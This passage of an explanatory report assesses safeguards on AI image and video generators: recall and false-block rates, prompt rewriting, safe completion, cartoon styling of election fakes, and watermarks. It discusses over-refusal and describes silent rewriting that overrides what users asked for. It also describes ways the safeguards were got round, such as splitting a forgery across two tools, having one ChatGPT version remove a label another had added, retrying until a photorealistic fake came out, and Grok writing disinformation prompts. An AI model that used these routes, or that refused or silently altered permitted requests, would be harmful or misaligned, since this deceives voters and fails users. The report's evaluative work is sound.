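In normal use, the prompt-layer check runs first, so the output check examines only the images that get past it. The output check caught 129 of these 156 images, or 83%. This is slightly lower than its overall recall of 87.3%, because images that get past the first check tend to be harder for the second to catch.

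If the two checks made their mistakes independently, the share that both missed would be the product of their separate miss rates:

(87/685) × (156/685) ≈ 0.127 × 0.228 ≈ 0.029.

If the two checks failed independently, about 2.9%, or 20 images, would be expected to get past both. In fact 3.9%, or 27 images, did, so the checks tend to fail on the same cases. The tendency is modest, and the evidence for it isn't overwhelming, because independent checks would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 20.

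Two checks probably tend to miss the same cases. Some images are close to the line the policy draws, which makes them difficult for any check. Some topics are also harder than others. If both checks are excellent on nudity but mediocre on forged documents, their misses will be concentrated among forged documents, even if within each topic one check's mistakes are unrelated to the other's. Multiplying the miss rates would therefore overstate the extra protection a provider would get from adding a third check.

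OpenAI also reports that 99.1% of the attempts ended safely. Most of them would have done so without the checks, because 2,427 of the 3,112 images didn't break the policy. The card doesn't report how many of those 2,427 images the checks would have blocked by mistake. A check that blocked every image would have a recall of 100%, so it's hard to judge the 96.1% recall without that number.

The grader also adds uncertainty, because it and the output check are both reasoning models that apply OpenAI's policies and may share blind spots. If both classify a violating image as acceptable, it isn't among the 685 and doesn't count as a miss, so the true recall could be lower than 96.1%. Chance matters less, since with 685 images the 95% range for the share missed is roughly 2.7% to 5.7%.

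### ChatGPT Images 2.5

OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.5 in September 2026, with two models called Sunburst and Flare. OpenAI tested both models and Images 2.0 on the same adversarial prompts. An unsafe image would have reached the user for 1.09% of the prompts with Sunburst, 1.41% with Flare and 1.64% with Images 2.0.

These differences are not statistically significant. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which takes only the prompts where two systems had different outcomes and tests whether they favour one system more than chance would explain. The improvement OpenAI could demonstrate was mainly in the images the models generated, before any were blocked. The new models produced significantly more images that OpenAI graded safe (77.0% for Sunburst and 79.4% for Flare, against 75.2%), so the checks had less to block.

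The April and September cards use different tests, so their results shouldn't be compared. In April, 27 of the 3,112 attempts with Images 2.0, or 0.87%, led to an unsafe image that neither check caught. In September the figure for Images 2.0 was 1.64%, but that doesn't mean the product became less safe. Nor does the difference between April's 0.87% and Sunburst's 1.09% mean that the new model is worse. OpenAI has also moved from asking whether an image fits a forbidden category to asking whether it could do real harm, which makes comparisons over time even harder.

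The results by topic are more informative than the averages. These are for Sunburst:

| Topic of the request | Image graded safe (%) | Blocked (%) | Unsafe image shown (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4 | 89.1 | 0.52 |
| Abuse | 72.9 | 25.4 | 1.69 |
| Self-harm | 76.6 | 22.3 | 1.13 |
| Violence and gore | 83.1 | 16.3 | 0.64 |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9 | 10.2 | 2.86 |
| Political | 90.4 | 9.2 | 0.35 |

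OpenAI blocked most of the sexual requests and answered most of the political ones with a picture that it graded safe. The protection works differently for the two topics, although they look about equally well protected in the last column. When someone asks for a sexual image, often no permitted picture comes close, and a model can recognise nudity. A request for a picture of a politician may lead to an ordinary portrait.

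The figure for political images is also harder to interpret. Some of the images counted as safe must be harmless versions of a harmful request. Others might show a false event without any visible violation. A photorealistic image of a closed polling station contains no gore, nudity or slogans, but it could keep people at home on election day. OpenAI doesn't publish the images, so outsiders can't tell how many are of this kind, and a 0.35% rate of unsafe images doesn't prove that the system reliably stops political fakes.

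Requests involving wrongdoing have the highest rate of unsafe images shown. Among those that didn't lead to a safe picture, about 22% (2.86 out of 13.06) ended with an unsafe image being shown, compared with about 0.6% for sexual requests. This fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that commercial generators rarely refused requests for forged records and fake login screens. A fake invoice looks like a real one, so an output check has little to recognise.

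All the topic figures rest on very few images. The percentages imply 193 sexual prompts, so Sunburst's 0.52% is one image and the 2.07% for Images 2.0 is four. For wrongdoing, they imply seven images with Sunburst and six with Images 2.0. The small differences in the last column could easily be due to chance, but the difference between blocking and answering is far too large for that.

### Sora 2 and the problem of rare violations

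The Sora 2 card is useful because it reports false blocks as well as recall. OpenAI ran thousands of adversarial prompts from its red-teaming through a "helpful-only" version of the video model, which doesn't refuse. It graded the resulting videos, then measured how many of the unsafe ones its checks blocked and how many of the harmless ones they let through. The last column here covers the rest of the harmless videos, which the checks blocked.

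| Category | Unsafe videos blocked (%) | Harmless videos blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity or sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.04 | 3.80 |
| Adult nudity or sexual content, with a real person's likeness | 98.40 | 2.40 |
| Self-harm | 99.70 | 5.40 |
| Violence and gore | 95.10 | 3.00 |
| Political persuasion | 95.52 | 1.33 |
| Extremism and hate | 96.82 | 0.89 |

Self-harm has the highest recall and the most false blocks, as expected if OpenAI set a cautious threshold there. But a threshold can't explain why the checks did better on both measures for sexual videos that used a real person's likeness than for those that didn't. Perhaps OpenAI ran additional classifiers on videos of real people. The table has no row for fraud or impersonation, where the harm depends most on context.

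As with prompt-layer checks, low error rates can still mean that nearly everything the check blocks is harmless. Take the first row and suppose that one request in 1,000 leads to a violating video, which is an invented figure. Out of a million videos, 1,000 are violating and 999,000 are not. The check blocks

- 0.9604 × 1,000 ≈ 960 violating videos, and
- 0.038 × 999,000 ≈ 37,960 harmless ones.

So of about 38,920 blocked videos, 97.5% are harmless. The check cuts the number of violating videos that get through from 1,000 to 40, but it also denies nearly 38,000 people a video they were entitled to. A single block is therefore poor evidence against a user. OpenAI said it used automation and human review to look for patterns of misuse, and gave users a chance to respond to penalties, which makes sense when most blocks are mistakes.

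Sora's 3.8% false-block rate probably overstates the errors in everyday use because it comes from a red-teaming set. Before OpenAI added chat-model refusals to the GPT-4o image generator, over-refusal was about 15 times as high on human red-teaming data as on realistic prompts. If Sora's false blocks fell by the same factor, they would be about 0.26% of harmless videos, and 73% of the blocked videos would be harmless. For half of all blocks to be correct, the false-block rate would have to be about 0.1%. The exact share of blocked videos that are harmless depends on the false-block rate on ordinary requests and how common violations are, neither of which OpenAI has published.

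On a large service, even a small miss rate can let many violating images through. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), people create more than 3 billion images a week with ChatGPT and its programming interface. If one in 1,000 of those broke the rules (the same invented share as before), and the checks missed 3.9% of them as in the April test, about 118,000 violating images would get through every week. The real number could be much smaller or larger. Many of the violations would presumably be minor, but a provider of this size can't stop at a recall of 96%.

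### What other companies publish

OpenAI designed, ran and graded all of these tests itself. Its competitors mostly give outsiders less to go on.

Google's model cards are detailed about quality. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026), for a cheaper relative of Nano Banana 2, contains 130 scores from side-by-side human comparisons, each with a margin of error. Its safety section lists policies, types of evaluation and mitigations, including "safety filtering", but contains no results. The same is true of the safety sections in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025), for Nano Banana Pro, and in its card for Nano Banana 2. None of the three cards reports how often the filters miss a violation. *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Google has since moved its Pics editor to a newer model, Nano Banana 2.1.

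For video, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) mentions "advanced production filters" and both human and automated red-teaming, again without figures. It also reports that Google has restricted the model's ability to change what people say in an existing video until the company better understands the risks. This safeguard doesn't depend on a filter's accuracy, but it also stops a film-maker from fixing an actor's fluffed line. The restriction still seems reasonable for now, because an output check couldn't determine whether the speaker had agreed to the new words.

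Google Cloud's documentation for Imagen gives more detail about how the filters work. It lists the categories and explains how customers can adjust the sensitivity or see scores for individual topics. This helps developers whose images have been blocked, but without error rates they can't tell how many harmless images a stricter setting would also block.

xAI has described its checks in much vaguer terms. When it restricted Grok's edits of real people in January 2026, the announcement quoted in Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) referred to "technological measures". That could mean a check on the prompt, a check on the output or a change to the model. The measurements that AI Forensics made on X don't show which.

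IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* cites researchers who told Wired that filters added to Grok since January appear to have reduced the undressing of real people. Users on deepfake forums complained about the tighter moderation, which is a mildly encouraging sign, but some people still got explicit material past the filters.

Cheng and colleagues' test of over-refusal provides some outside evidence about Black Forest Labs, the developer of FLUX. FLUX1.1 Pro and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large both relied on output checks, but FLUX1.1 Pro blocked far more of the harmless prompts and responded safely to far more of the harmful ones. Evidently, products that check every image can still differ widely in what they block. It is unclear how Midjourney's checks compare with these.

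Users sometimes notice a change in a filter before the company explains it. In late April 2026, Grok users reported that their edits of AI-generated images, including harmless ones, were being blocked with the message "Content Moderated", according to PiunikaWeb (2026). By 1 May, some said that sexual edits were working again in Grok's "Imagine" tab, while the filters still interfered with edits made through chat. These complaints were gathered from Reddit, so they give little indication of how many people were affected. Without published error rates, users could not tell whether xAI had fixed a fault or loosened its rules.

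## Rewriting the prompt

Checks on prompts and images either let a request through or stop it. A provider can also change the request through prompt rewriting, in which software, usually a language model, edits the user's text before it reaches the generator.

The main purpose of rewriting a prompt is to get a better picture. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*, a guide for developers who use Imagen, gives the example of a prompt for a raccoon in formal clothes and a top hat, painted in the style of Van Gogh, which the rewriter expands into a long paragraph with a bow tie, thick brushstrokes, background colours and dramatic light. Google Cloud's *Turn the prompt rewriter off* describes how the rewriter for Veo, Google's video generator, can add camera movements and sound effects.

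Rewriting can also make a request safer. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* describes how Azure, the company's cloud service, rewrites DALL·E 3 prompts by default to steer the model away from public figures, studios' copyrighted characters and harmful content such as sexual imagery.

### A nurse, a musician and a can of cola

Suppose someone types a harmless prompt: "Paul McCartney and a nurse sharing a can of Coke at a bus stop". According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), ChatGPT filled in missing details, removed the names of public figures, gave people specific attributes and described branded objects generically. A rewriter that follows those rules might send the generator this instead:

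"A photo of an elderly musician with a guitar case and a young male nurse of South Asian descent in blue scrubs. They are sharing a red can of cola at a bus stop on a rainy evening."

The rain, the scrubs and the nurse's ethnicity fill in details that the user didn't specify. The other changes override what the user typed by removing McCartney and the can of Coke. If the generator draws the new text perfectly, it would get full marks on a TIFA quiz written from that text, but it would lose marks for the singer and the brand on a quiz written from the original prompt. Neither quiz would check for the sunny morning that the user had imagined.

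This may explain why studies disagree about whether rewriting improves faithfulness. Kamath and colleagues found that it raised benchmark scores, but benchmarks mostly check whether the requested elements are present and don't penalise invented extras. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024), Jahani, Manning and colleagues gave 1,893 people a target image and at least ten attempts to reproduce it. They randomly assigned each person to DALL·E 2, DALL·E 3 with its usual hidden rewriting, or DALL·E 3 with an instruction to leave the prompt alone. Hidden rewriting removed 58% of DALL·E 3's advantage over DALL·E 2 in similarity to the target.

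That figure probably understates the damage in this task, since the instruction didn't stop all rewriting. But GPT-4 rewrote the prompts without access to the target, so any detail it added was likely to be wrong. Someone with only a vague idea for a picture might have welcomed the same details.

Newer work tries to limit how much the rewriter invents. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) contrasts an "enhancer", which alters every prompt, with a "translator", which alters a prompt only when the user's intent is unclear. *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) first generates an image from the original prompt, then gives both to the language model so that it can base its additions on the image.

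### DALL·E 3 and Gemini

When OpenAI added DALL·E 3 to ChatGPT in October 2023, it made automatic prompt rewriting standard. In an early trial, the people in the images had tended to be white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned ChatGPT to describe more diverse people when a prompt left such details open. OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting "may alter the meaning of the prompt". Early versions sometimes added people to scenes or gave human characteristics to non-human things.

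Rewriting presumably also helped to keep public figures out of pictures. The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3* reports a 500-prompt test of indirect requests, such as one for "a famous pop star". ChatGPT refused 33.8% of the prompts and the output check blocked another 29.0%. More than a third led to a picture, but only 0.7% showed a public figure. The test doesn't separate the effect of rewriting from the generator's own tendency to draw strangers.

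In February 2024, Google paused the generation of images of people in its Gemini app, three weeks after adding the feature, because some of the images were historically inaccurate or offensive. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) explained that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, which makes sense for a prompt like "someone walking a dog", but had failed to allow for cases that clearly should not show a range. A prompt for the US Senate of 1800 would be such a case. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

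Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, wrote about "tuning" and didn't mention prompt rewriting. Hidden instructions to a rewriter could produce these errors, but changes to the model itself could too, so Google's account doesn't establish that rewriting caused them.

### Can users see the new text or switch it off?

Rewriting has since become more deeply embedded. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Image generation*, the chat model automatically revises the prompt. Developers can read the revised version in a field called "revised_prompt", but the guide lists no way to turn revision off. Developers decide whether the people using their apps see that text.

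Developers can switch off the rewriter in Imagen and Veo 2, though Google warns in its guides that this may reduce quality. Google returns the rewritten text only if the original prompt had fewer than 30 words. This seems backwards, since someone who writes a long, careful prompt has more to lose from an unseen change. Venice's image service guide, *Prompt Enhancement*, describes rewriting that developers must switch on themselves.

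Turning rewriting off can make a generator much less capable. Chu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Pixel is All You Need*, gave generators a picture of a card with a question on it and told them to complete the task by writing in an empty box. Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1 got 86.0% right with a rewriter and none without one. It also got none right when the researchers deleted only the answer from the rewritten prompt, which shows that the generator could draw the answer but couldn't work it out. The researchers couldn't run the same comparison on GPT-Image-2.5 or Google's Gemini image models because they couldn't disable those models' rewriting.

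This matters for dangerous knowledge as well as for quizzes. If the language model supplies the facts for an infographic about a toxin, it can also leave them out, and the generator may not be able to supply them itself. This doesn't protect against a user who already has the recipe and types it in.

### Rewriting to avoid mistaken refusals

Cheng and colleagues tested whether rewriting could reduce over-refusal on prompts from OVERT that sounded suspicious but were harmless. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash make each prompt "more ethical and safe" while keeping its meaning and, where possible, its sensitive words. People judged that the meaning had survived in 66.2% of the prompts about sexual content and only 44.0% of those about illegal activities.

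Rewrites that added a safe context, such as an educational purpose, mostly kept the prompt's meaning. Those that replaced sensitive words with neutral ones often changed the subject. For instance, a prompt about research into pornography makes little sense if the rewriter removes the reference to pornography.

The last column below estimates the share of users who would get the picture they asked for. Before rewriting, this is the share of prompts that the system accepted. After rewriting, it is the share accepted multiplied by the share of prompts that kept their meaning.

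| Topic and system | Refused, before → after (%) | Accepted with meaning intact, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content: Imagen 3 | 68.0 → 50.5 | 32 → 33 |
| Sexual content: DALL·E 3, website | 36.5 → 7.0 | 64 → 62 |
| Sexual content: FLUX1.1 Pro | 62.0 → 41.9 | 38 → 38 |
| Illegal activities: Imagen 3 | 48.0 → 2.0 | 52 → 43 |
| Illegal activities: DALL·E 3, website | 74.0 → 3.0 | 26 → 43 |
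| Illegal activities: FLUX1.1 Pro | 72.5 → 46.0 | 28 → 24 |

Refusals fell in every row, sometimes sharply, but only one row shows a clear gain for users. Even these estimates are probably optimistic, because they assume that prompts were accepted equally often whether or not they kept their meaning. A prompt that had lost its sensitive subject was presumably easier to accept.

Rewriting probably affected the systems differently because they check content at different stages. FLUX1.1 Pro checks the finished image, so softer wording helped only if it changed the image. Google's listed filter for dangerous content checks only the prompt, while its filters for sexual content also check the image. That would explain why rewriting removed nearly all of Imagen 3's refusals about illegal activities but only about a quarter of those about sexual content.

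Much of the loss came from rewriting prompts that the systems would have accepted anyway. A better method would leave those alone.

### Prompt projection, step by step

*Inference-Only Prompt Projection for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with TV Guarantees* (Lee, Yoon and Kang, 2026) proposes a method that tries to find a prompt that is unlikely to produce an unsafe image and is as close as possible in meaning to the original. The method requires no change to the generator.

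1. A language model proposes 16 rewrites of the prompt. Its instructions are to preserve the main subjects, composition, background and style, and to edit only the unsafe parts.
2. A language model classifies each version as safe or unsafe. The unsafety score *u* is the probability it gives to "unsafe", divided by the total it gives to both answers.
3. The software gives each version, including the original, a cost of *d* + 20 × max(*u* − 0.05, 0), where *d* is the distance in meaning from the original. It keeps the version with the lowest cost and searches again from there, for up to three rounds, stopping early once *u* is at most 0.05.
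4. The generator draws the chosen version, and a model that can analyse images scores the result in the same way. If the score is above 0.05, the whole process starts again, up to a set number of attempts.

Suppose a prompt for a samurai battle with severed limbs has an unsafety score of 0.60 (the scores in this example are invented). Its cost is 0 + 20 × 0.55 = 11. A rewrite that turns the severed limbs into bloody wounds might have a distance of 0.1 and a score of 0.10, for a cost of 1.1. A rewrite that shows the samurai fighting in intact armour might have a distance of 0.3 and a score of 0.04, for a cost of 0.3, so the software would choose it. A harmless prompt that scores below 0.05 has a cost of zero, so no rewrite can have a lower one.

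Lee and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to any safeguard. For a given prompt,

unsafe share after ≥ unsafe share before − TV,

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new systems give to any set of images. If a prompt produces unsafe images half the time, cutting that to 4% requires a TV of at least 0.46. The safeguard has to change the output substantially, but nothing in the proof requires it to change the output for harmless prompts.

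With Stable Diffusion 1.5, the method reduced the share of inappropriate images from 51% to 4% on the main set of harmful prompts, and from 36% to 6% on I2P. Four known techniques for disguising harmful prompts raised the share on the main set from 4% to at most 6%. The method left 97.7% of 3,000 ordinary photo captions unchanged, compared with 25.9% for POSI, an earlier rewriting method. CLIPScore and FID barely changed. Two methods that block prompts instead of rewriting them rejected 13.5% and 32.9% of the same captions.

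The whole process, including generation, took about 0.4 to 0.6 seconds per prompt on powerful hardware. Scoring images throughout the search, instead of mostly scoring text, took four to five times as long.

Ordinary photo captions are an easy test, though, because few of them resemble OVERT's suspicious-sounding prompts, which are much more likely to be changed unnecessarily. Lee and colleagues also didn't have people judge how much permitted content the rewritten harmful prompts kept. The three generators they used date from 2022 and 2023, and the published procedure returns the last image even if it fails the final check. A commercial provider would presumably block that image.

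### Safe completion in ChatGPT Images 2.0

Safe completion means fulfilling a permitted version of a risky request instead of refusing it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained chat models to do this. The training penalises unsafe answers in proportion to their severity and rewards helpful ones, including those that help only indirectly. GPT-5, which was trained this way, was more helpful than OpenAI's earlier o3 model, and its remaining failures were less severe.

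The thinking mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0 uses the same approach for pictures. OpenAI ran its adversarial prompts through both modes. It repeated them in thinking mode because the first run produced too few violations to measure recall well.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images generated | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Violating images caught by at least one check (recall) | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
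| Violating images missed, as a share of attempts | 27 (0.87%) | 58 (0.84%) |

Thinking mode generated less than a third as many violating images per attempt, but almost the same share got past the checks. Because the counts are small, the true shares could be about 0.6% to 1.3% in standard mode and 0.6% to 1.1% in thinking mode, so thinking mode could be modestly better or worse on this measure.

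The most likely reason for the lower recall is that safe completion removes the easy cases. Suppose 1,000 attempts in standard mode produce 160 obvious violations, which the checks all catch, and 60 subtle ones, of which they miss 14%. Then 8.4 images get through, and recall is 96.2%. Now suppose thinking mode turns all but seven of the obvious requests into harmless pictures and leaves the subtle ones unchanged. The same 8.4 get through, but out of only 67 violations, so recall falls to 87.5%. These inputs are invented, but they nearly reproduce OpenAI's figures without the checks getting any worse.

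Safe completion may also create images that are harder to judge. A toned-down version of a gory scene is probably close to the policy's limit, where both the checks and OpenAI's grader are more likely to make mistakes. If so, some of the 58 missed images could be milder than the 27 from standard mode. OpenAI found milder failures for text but hasn't published the severity of the images.

Safe completion has advantages even if the same number of violating images reach users. The checks had to block a violating image in 21.1% of attempts in standard mode and 5.8% in thinking mode, so more requests ended with a picture in thinking mode. Fewer violating images would also get through if someone found a way around the checks.

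The system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 has no separate figures for thinking mode, but its results for hateful content show a similar pattern. OpenAI reports that the Sunburst model produced a safe image for 87.7% of those prompts, up from 82.7% with Images 2.0, while the share of unsafe images shown stayed at 0.36%. The card doesn't show how much of the increase came from safe completion.

### Is a silent change worse than a refusal?

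A user whose prompt is refused knows that the provider has intervened. If a rewriter instead silently replaces Paul McCartney with an unknown musician, the user may think the model is bad at faces and keep rewording the prompt in vain. Jahani and colleagues attribute about half of the improvement from DALL·E 2 to DALL·E 3 to users adapting their prompts by trial and error. Hidden rewriting makes this harder because users can't easily tell which words had which effect.

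The problem is worse when the user can't recognise the change. A teacher who asks for a picture of a historical parliament may not know which faces are wrong, and neither will the class. Silent changes are also harder for outsiders to monitor than refusals, which software can count. Cheng and colleagues needed people to judge whether a rewritten prompt kept its meaning. A company could therefore advertise a lower refusal rate while fulfilling fewer requests as written.

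A refusal gives the user nothing and can feel like an accusation. Most people who ask for a can of Coke would probably accept an unbranded cola. Telling users about every added raindrop and lamp post would be tedious, and telling them exactly which words caused a change would help people who want to get around the rules. OpenAI's evaluators preferred safe completions to refusals, but they were judging written answers, which can include a note about what was left out. Users usually can't identify such omissions from a picture alone.

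A short notice would answer most of the objections. The instructions for using DALL·E 3 already told ChatGPT to summarise the prompts it had used, according to The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI*. For text models, *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the refusal but adds an explanation and a constructive alternative. A provider can also announce a rule publicly, as OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) does for its cartoon-style pictures of election interference.

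A generator needs to tell the user when it replaces something they specified, but hardly needs to when it fills a gap in the prompt. A notice such as "This shows an invented musician, because I can't depict real ones" would be enough, and would reveal little to someone trying to evade the rules. Even an unannounced substitution is often better than a refusal when the picture is a joke or a decoration, but it is worse when someone might rely on the picture as a record of what a person or event looked like.

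## Delivering a weaker or labelled image instead of refusing

A provider can also accept a risky request and deliver an image that is harder to misuse. Suppose someone asks for a photo of a man stuffing a stack of mail ballots into a drop box. The generator could draw the scene as a cartoon, which shows everything the prompt describes but won't pass for a photograph. It could make a realistic photo in which the man posts ordinary letters, so that nothing suggests fraud. Or it could produce the requested photo and add a label, on the picture or hidden in the file, recording that AI made it.

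Election fakes are a good test of these methods because, unlike fake nudes, they do most of their harm by being believed.

### OpenAI's cartoon rule

During the 2024 US election campaign, OpenAI relied more on refusing. Michigan Public (2024) reported that ChatGPT Plus refused a prompt for an image of ballot-box stuffing because the image could be seen as promoting election fraud. In the month before the vote, OpenAI rejected more than 250,000 requests for pictures of the two main parties' presidential and vice-presidential candidates, according to a figure that Greene et al. (2025) cite. Many of those requests were presumably jokes.

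These refusals were also patchy. Earlier that year, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories* reported that ChatGPT Plus and three other tools, tested with 40 prompts, produced election disinformation in 41% of cases. OpenAI (2024) later reported no evidence that any influence operation aimed at the US election had gone viral with the help of its models. But OpenAI was also looking for such operations and disrupting them, so it's unclear how much the refusals contributed.

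In October 2026, two weeks before the US midterm elections, OpenAI announced that it now applies "image stylization" when a user requests an image that depicts election interference or may discourage voting. The result looks like a cartoon, so viewers are less likely to mistake an imagined scene for "documentary evidence", but users can still create illustrations and social commentary. Josh Lawson, OpenAI's head of elections, told CNET that the aim was to "degrade the evidentiary value of an image". In the Gizmodo article *ChatGPT's Election-Related Anti-Deepfake Measures Are Intriguing, but Incomplete*, Pearl (2026) quotes Lawson as also calling the rule "another layer of friction" for bad actors.

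The reasoning is sound for scenes that somebody might claim to have witnessed. A photo of ballots in a bin looks like proof because viewers assume a camera was there. Even a detailed drawing doesn't prove that the scene happened, so the cartoon can follow the prompt completely and still be useless to a forger.

Changing the style helps much less when the deception is in the words. A cartoon poster with the wrong election date could mislead as many voters as a photographic one. OpenAI's ban on election interference covers cartoons too, so ChatGPT should refuse to make the poster, but that prevents the harm by refusing the request rather than by changing the style.

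The software also has to recognise which requests fall under the rule. "A man emptying ballots into a bin" is easy to recognise, but a request for a plain picture of a closed polling station might not be.

### What the Brennan Center found

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, ran the most useful independent tests of these safeguards between February and August 2026. Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, described the method in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*.

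The researchers started from familiar conspiracy theories about American elections, such as rigged voting machines and mail ballot fraud. They asked major chatbots how to make convincing content supporting these theories, and all the chatbots helped. They then asked for 100 prompts that would work in any generator. Most chatbots refused, explaining that they couldn't help spread disinformation, but Grok wrote the prompts. In one run it noted that its rules did not list election disinformation as disallowed. The researchers used the prompts to request images, video and audio, then showed the fakes to chatbots and asked whether they were authentic.

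Every tool produced convincing fakes. Examples in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) include a person stuffing ballots into a drop box, a raid on a voter registration drive and a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. Norden was surprised that the tools often added things nobody had asked for, such as government seals and real officials, which made the fakes more persuasive.

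In October the researchers reran the image prompts on six generators. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports real safety improvements at only one company, OpenAI. The table also draws on a summary in *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (EconoTimes, 2026).

| Generator | Earlier tests, 2026 | October 2026 |
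|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | occasionally made realistic fakes | consistently drew election-fraud scenes as cartoons |
| Gemini (Google) | made fakes with a visible watermark | made more realistic fakes with only an invisible watermark |
| Meta AI | refused in April to make a fake executive order on mail voting | made the order, with some garbled text |
| The other three | made fakes | little change |

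The October test used the same prompts as before, so the comparison over time is fair. But the Brennan Center had published its study in August and contacted the companies the same day, so OpenAI had two months to work on the kinds of request the study described. ChatGPT may have improved less on other prompts. Norden's summary that every tool made "a decent number" of deceptive items shows that a persistent user could get fakes from all of them, but not how often a casual user would.

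Two of the examples show how partial compliance can fail. When the researchers asked for a fake Homeland Security memo, ChatGPT's slower "thinking" version declined, but offered to make one labelled as fictional, from a "Department of Hypothetical Security". It refused to remove the label. The researchers then gave the memo to ChatGPT's fast version, which removed the label and corrected the department's name. The slower version's offer was sensible, but the label was only a safeguard if no other version of ChatGPT would remove it. By October OpenAI had fixed this. The fast version drew the memo as a cartoon, and the slower one refused outright.

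In the other example, the researchers asked Runway's image generator for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots. It drew the scene but showed ordinary mail instead of ballots. The researchers then uploaded the picture to Gemini and asked it to replace the mail with ballots, which it did.

Leaving out a detail is the weakest of the methods, at least when the rest of the picture is realistic, because the incriminating object is usually small and current generators are good at small edits. Splitting the job also makes each request look less suspicious. Runway's tool made a picture of someone with letters, and Gemini only had to turn the letters into something else. The split may not have been necessary, since Gemini might have drawn the whole scene anyway, but Runway's tool still did most of the would-be forger's work. Ahmed concludes that refusing outright is perhaps best in some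 cases.

### CNET, Gizmodo and NewsGuard

Journalists tested OpenAI's new rule soon after the announcement and got opposite results when they asked for photorealistic images. CNET's reporter asked ChatGPT for an image of immigration agents at a polling place and received a cartoon. ChatGPT refused to make a photorealistic version. At Gizmodo, Pearl asked for a security-camera picture of someone secretly emptying a backpack of ballots into a bin in a church car park in Duluth, Minnesota. ChatGPT again drew a cartoon, but it produced a photorealistic version when Pearl asked for one.

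Pearl made a first attempt at an election deepfake and thought the result looked a little staged, but found it plausible enough to add a watermark before publishing it at full size.

Two trials with different prompts can't establish how often the follow-up works. Even if the prompts had been identical, one success in two tries would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%. But Pearl's result is enough to show that the rule wasn't reliable, and a low success rate is less reassuring than it sounds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

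1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*.

If each attempt had only a 20% chance of producing a realistic picture (an invented figure), a forger would have a 67% chance of getting at least one in five attempts and an 89% chance in ten. To make retrying useless, OpenAI's system would have to record that it chose the cartoon style for safety and apply the same restriction to every later request in the conversation. It could also treat repeated attempts as a sign of misuse. Judging these later requests should be easier than judging a fresh prompt, because the system has already classified the scene.

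Pearl also gave the Duluth prompt to Gemini, which replied that it couldn't generate unsafe images. This refusal is compatible with the Brennan Center's finding that Gemini had become easier to use for fakes, because Pearl's prompt explicitly described the person as "secretly" dumping ballots, and Gemini might respond differently to other wordings. Pearl objects that Gemini gave a possible satirist the same answer it would give a fraudster.

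NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news, reports in *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) that OpenAI's new image generator produced images conveying false, disparaging claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases.

That may not conflict with the Brennan Center's praise for ChatGPT, because OpenAI's cartoon rule covers election interference and discouraging people from voting. A realistic picture of a candidate in an embarrassing situation isn't clearly either. ChatGPT could therefore turn every ballot-stuffing prompt into a cartoon and still do badly on NewsGuard's test.

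The gap between NewsGuard's 80% and OpenAI's figure of 0.35% for unsafe political images is even wider. The two tests used different prompts, and OpenAI judged its images against its own policy, whereas NewsGuard counted images that conveyed a false claim. NewsGuard's figure applies only to the claims it chose to test, not to political images in general, but it more directly measures whether someone who wants to smear a candidate can get a usable picture. A cartoon rule that covered damaging scenes with real candidates would address such smears without stopping political cartoonists.

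### Watermarks and metadata

Provenance data is metadata or a watermark recording that an item was made by AI and by which tool. The main standard for metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The generator attaches a digitally signed record to the file, and the signature lets software detect tampering. As Campaigns & Elections' *OpenAI Outlines Election Safeguards Ahead of Midterms* explains, this record travels with the image. It is stored alongside the picture, so a screenshot copies the picture without the record. Many websites also strip metadata from uploads.

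SynthID, developed by Google DeepMind, watermarks an image by making small changes to pixels across it that people can't see but a matching detector can recognise. The watermark is designed to remain detectable after screenshots and modifications, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI prepares ChatGPT for the election misinformation wave*. Heavy alteration can still destroy it, and redrawing the image with another model may too.

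| | Visible label | C2PA metadata | SynthID watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it is | on the picture | in the file | in the pixels |
| After a screenshot | remains | lost | designed to remain |
| After editing | easy to crop or paint out | kept only if the software preserves it | designed to survive moderate changes |
| Who can read it | anyone who looks | software that checks for it | a SynthID detector |

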